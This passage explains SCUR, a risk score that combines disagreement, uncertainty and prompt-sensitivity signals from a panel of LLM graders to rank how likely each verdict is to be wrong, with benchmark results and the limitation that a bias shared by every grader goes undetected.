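Here $p_{ijc}$ is the probability that grader $j$ gives to the first option for item $i$ under condition $c$. The panel's shared preference is $q_i$, the grader follows it with strength $a_j$, and the grader's general leaning towards the first option is $b_j$. Changing the prompt shifts all graders by $\delta_c$ and this grader by a further $\kappa_{jc}$. The remainder is $\varepsilon_{ijc}$.

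To predict one grader's probability for an item, the method uses only the other graders' replies to that item. SCUR then combines three warning signs: the average prediction is close to 50%, a grader's actual probability is uncertain or differs from the prediction, or the predicted probabilities are sensitive to changes in the prompt. It converts each sign to a percentile $z$ among unlabelled reference items and calculates

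$$\text{SCUR} = 1 - \big[(1-z_1)(1-z_2)(1-z_3)\big]^{1/3}$$

Percentiles of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 give a risk of 0.66, compared with an ordinary average of 0.53. One strong warning sign therefore counts for more than it would in an average.

SCUR ranked errors better than all four simpler measures on every benchmark, but its lead in AUROC over the best of them was only 0.004 to 0.029. The gain was clearer among the verdicts with the lowest risk scores. In the half of MMLU verdicts that SCUR ranked safest, 6.2% were wrong, compared with 7.9% for the best simpler measure. SCUR only ranks verdicts, so a risk of 0.66 doesn't mean a 66% chance of error, and a developer needs labels to convert its scores into probabilities of error.

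Ba and colleagues designed the method partly to catch errors that most of the panel shares, and they report that it detects these errors better than the alternatives do. It can catch one if a grader confidently disagrees with the rest or if changing the prompt weakens the panel's preference. But $q_i$ describes what the graders jointly prefer, not which answer is correct. If a bias affects every grader and persists under every prompt, the model counts it as part of that preference and the risk score stays low. Detecting such an error requires a human label or another source of evidence that doesn't share the bias.
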